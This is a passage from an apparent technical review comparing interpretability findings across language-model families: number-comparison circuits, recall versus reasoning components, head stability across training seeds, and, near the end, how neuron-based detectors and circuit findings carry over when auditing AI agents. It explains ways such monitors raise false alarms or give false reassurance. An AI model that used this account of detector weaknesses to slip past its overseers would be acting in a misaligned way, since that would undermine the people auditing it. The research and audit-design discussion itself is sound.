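The answer could also be present in earlier layers of the Qwen models, along a direction with too little variation to appear in a plot of the first two PCA components. Training a linear classifier on each layer of all six models would test this.

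The tokenizers differ too. Qwen splits 1923 into four single-digit tokens, while Llama splits it into two, so Qwen has to combine more tokens before it can compare the numbers. This might explain why the answer appears early in Llama, but not why it does in Gemma, which also splits numbers into single digits. The paper labels only Llama and Gemma as instruction-tuned, so tuning could contribute, although the standard Qwen3 releases are also instruction-tuned.

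It is also unclear whether the heads represent "greater than" or just "Yes". Every question asks whether the first number is greater, so the answer is "Yes" exactly when it is. Adding questions such as "Is 1923 < 1987?", where the answer is "Yes" but the first number is smaller, would distinguish the two.

The agreement within the Qwen family is weaker than the paper suggests. The strongest connection between heads scores 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. For Qwen3-4B, the table of connections lists head 6 of layer 22, although head 5 scored highest, so the researchers may have traced the wrong head or mislabelled it. All four models have a few influential heads about 60–67% of the way through their layers, but the wider circuit is clear only in the two smallest.

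### Recall and reasoning

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about model families in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, but their published results cover only one model. Their abstract reports that in Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral, the early and middle layers support recall of facts and the deeper layers support reasoning. According to the methods section, they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for all the analysis, and the conclusion leaves Llama and Mistral for future work.

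Researchers compared 30 recall prompts with 30 reasoning prompts. Of the model's 784 attention heads, 239 consistently responded more strongly to recall prompts and 219 to reasoning prompts. About a third of the MLP neurons also responded very differently to the two kinds of prompt. Disabling the recall components lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling random components lowered each by 2%.

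With 30 questions of each kind, one question is worth 3.3 points, so a drop of 15 points is only four or five questions. The 2% changes are smaller than one question, so they must be averages over several runs or use some other scale, but the paper doesn't explain this.

The layer results are also inconsistent. The summary places reasoning in layers 17 to 27, but the cross-validated table lists only layers 1, 2 and 18 as specialised for reasoning, and puts layers 17, 19 and 25 under recall.

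Many of the selected units may simply respond to the length or vocabulary of the prompts. One recall prompt asks for the capital of France. The matching reasoning prompt says that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. Other reasoning prompts are translation puzzles in languages such as Chickasaw.

Even if the result held in all three families, it would not contradict the number-comparison study, because the two studies work at different levels of detail. A third of Qwen2.5-7B's MLP neurons is about 177,000 neurons, which together serve two very broad kinds of task. Bhardia and colleagues looked for individual heads behind one narrow computation. Llama and Qwen could both handle recall mostly in their early layers and still compare numbers with quite different heads.

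Even within one model, results can depend on whether circuits are measured in neurons or in larger components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablating a task's own attention heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by 0.7 points more than ablating those of another task. With MLP neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. But the neurons varied much more from one example to the next. Those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up 3.9% of the circuit for a single example, compared with 88.6% for heads and blocks. Two models that share few neurons for a task may therefore differ no more than one model does between two examples of that task.

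In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes asking separately whether components in two models do the same job, develop at the same point in training, sit at similar depths, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight or activation space. He examined heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models. These heads emerged at about the same time in all of them, after roughly 2 billion tokens of text, but their positions varied more. Whether these models look alike therefore depends on whether a study compares the timing of the heads or their positions.

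### Which comparisons can bear the most

A difference is easier to interpret when the two models have more in common.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference can show |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one model | Neuron numbering, tokenizer, design, training run | What changed during training |
| Base model and its tuned version | Neuron numbering, tokenizer, design | What tuning changed, if the prompt format isn't the cause |
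| Sizes within a family | Usually the tokenizer, and similar data and design | An effect of size, mixed with chance differences between training runs |
| Different families | The general transformer design | That the models differ, but not why |

Two checkpoints of the same model may use different neurons to carry out the same method. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that a circuit's components can change late in training while its algorithm stays the same. The algorithm was also similar in models of very different sizes, although larger models used more components. Finding more role neurons in a 70-billion-parameter model than in an 8-billion-parameter one may therefore reveal little about the role.

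A difference in role neurons between a base model and its tuned version may come from the prompt, since the base model may not treat a persona as an instruction.

When comparing models from different families, the most useful baseline is how much two training runs of the same design differ. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models, changing only the random seed between runs of the same design. They trained each design with two to eight layers 50 times and each 12-layer design five times. They then used attention patterns on 100 prompts to match each attention head to the most similar head in the same layer of another run.

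In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best matches fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was generally 40–80% of the way through the network. The top heads for comparing numbers are within that range in all six models, at 47–67% of the depth, so retraining one of the Qwen models might also move the computation to different heads. The four Qwen models agree, which is some evidence that chance isn't the whole explanation, but there is only one Llama model and one Gemma model to compare them with.

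Bali and colleagues also found that switching the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, which applies weight decay differently, made heads in the deeper models much more stable with almost no change in performance. A difference in role neurons between two families could therefore come from a training setting that hardly affects what the models can do. The residual stream was more stable than the heads throughout. Their largest model has 124 million parameters, so the size of these effects in an 8-billion-parameter model is unknown.

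Another approach is to test for a shared mechanism without identifying it first. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an algorithm for this and demonstrates it on toy models and pretrained language models. It could help in cases like Llama and Gemma, where researchers stopped tracing the circuit because no heads stood out.

### Consequences for audits

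An auditor who has a neuron-based detector for one model family has to rebuild it for another. Suppose the detector flags faulty tool calls in Llama by combining the activations of 50 MLP neurons and comparing the result with a threshold. The neuron indices, weights and threshold don't carry over to Gemma, so the auditor can reuse only the method for building the detector, as Ke and colleagues did across three families. *CircuitKIT* similarly can't supply ready-made statistics for its knowledge-editing methods, because those statistics depend on each model's activations.

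The rebuilt detector also needs new validation. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, of which 100 are faulty. A detector that catches 90% of the faulty calls and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones raises 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones. If the version for another model catches just as many faulty calls but wrongly flags 6% of the good ones, it raises 594 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are correct falls from 31% to 13%. The auditor can measure these error rates only by testing the detector on labelled transcripts from the new model. Within a lineage, the old neurons are a sensible starting point, but the detector still needs retesting because fine-tuning can change what they respond to.

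Failing to find a known circuit is weak evidence that a model lacks the behaviour. An auditor who searched Llama for Qwen's number-comparison circuit might not find it, even though Llama answers 98.1% of the questions correctly.

Findings about circuits, like findings about role neurons, have to be accompanied by tests of what the model does. In an experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, *CircuitKIT* found a circuit for refusing harmful requests that recovered 85% of the refusal signal when the rest of the model received activations from harmless requests. When the rest of the model was set to zero instead, the same circuit's output favoured complying. An audit that used only one of these tests could give false reassurance or a false alarm.

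Outside auditors can't make any of these measurements on a closed model. Results from an open model are a poor substitute, even when the same company made both, unless the two come from the same pretrained weights. The developer would have to give auditors access to the weights or run the procedure for them. If the developer ran it, the auditors could choose the prompts, thresholds and random controls in advance, but they would still need a way to check that the developer had followed the instructions and reported every result.
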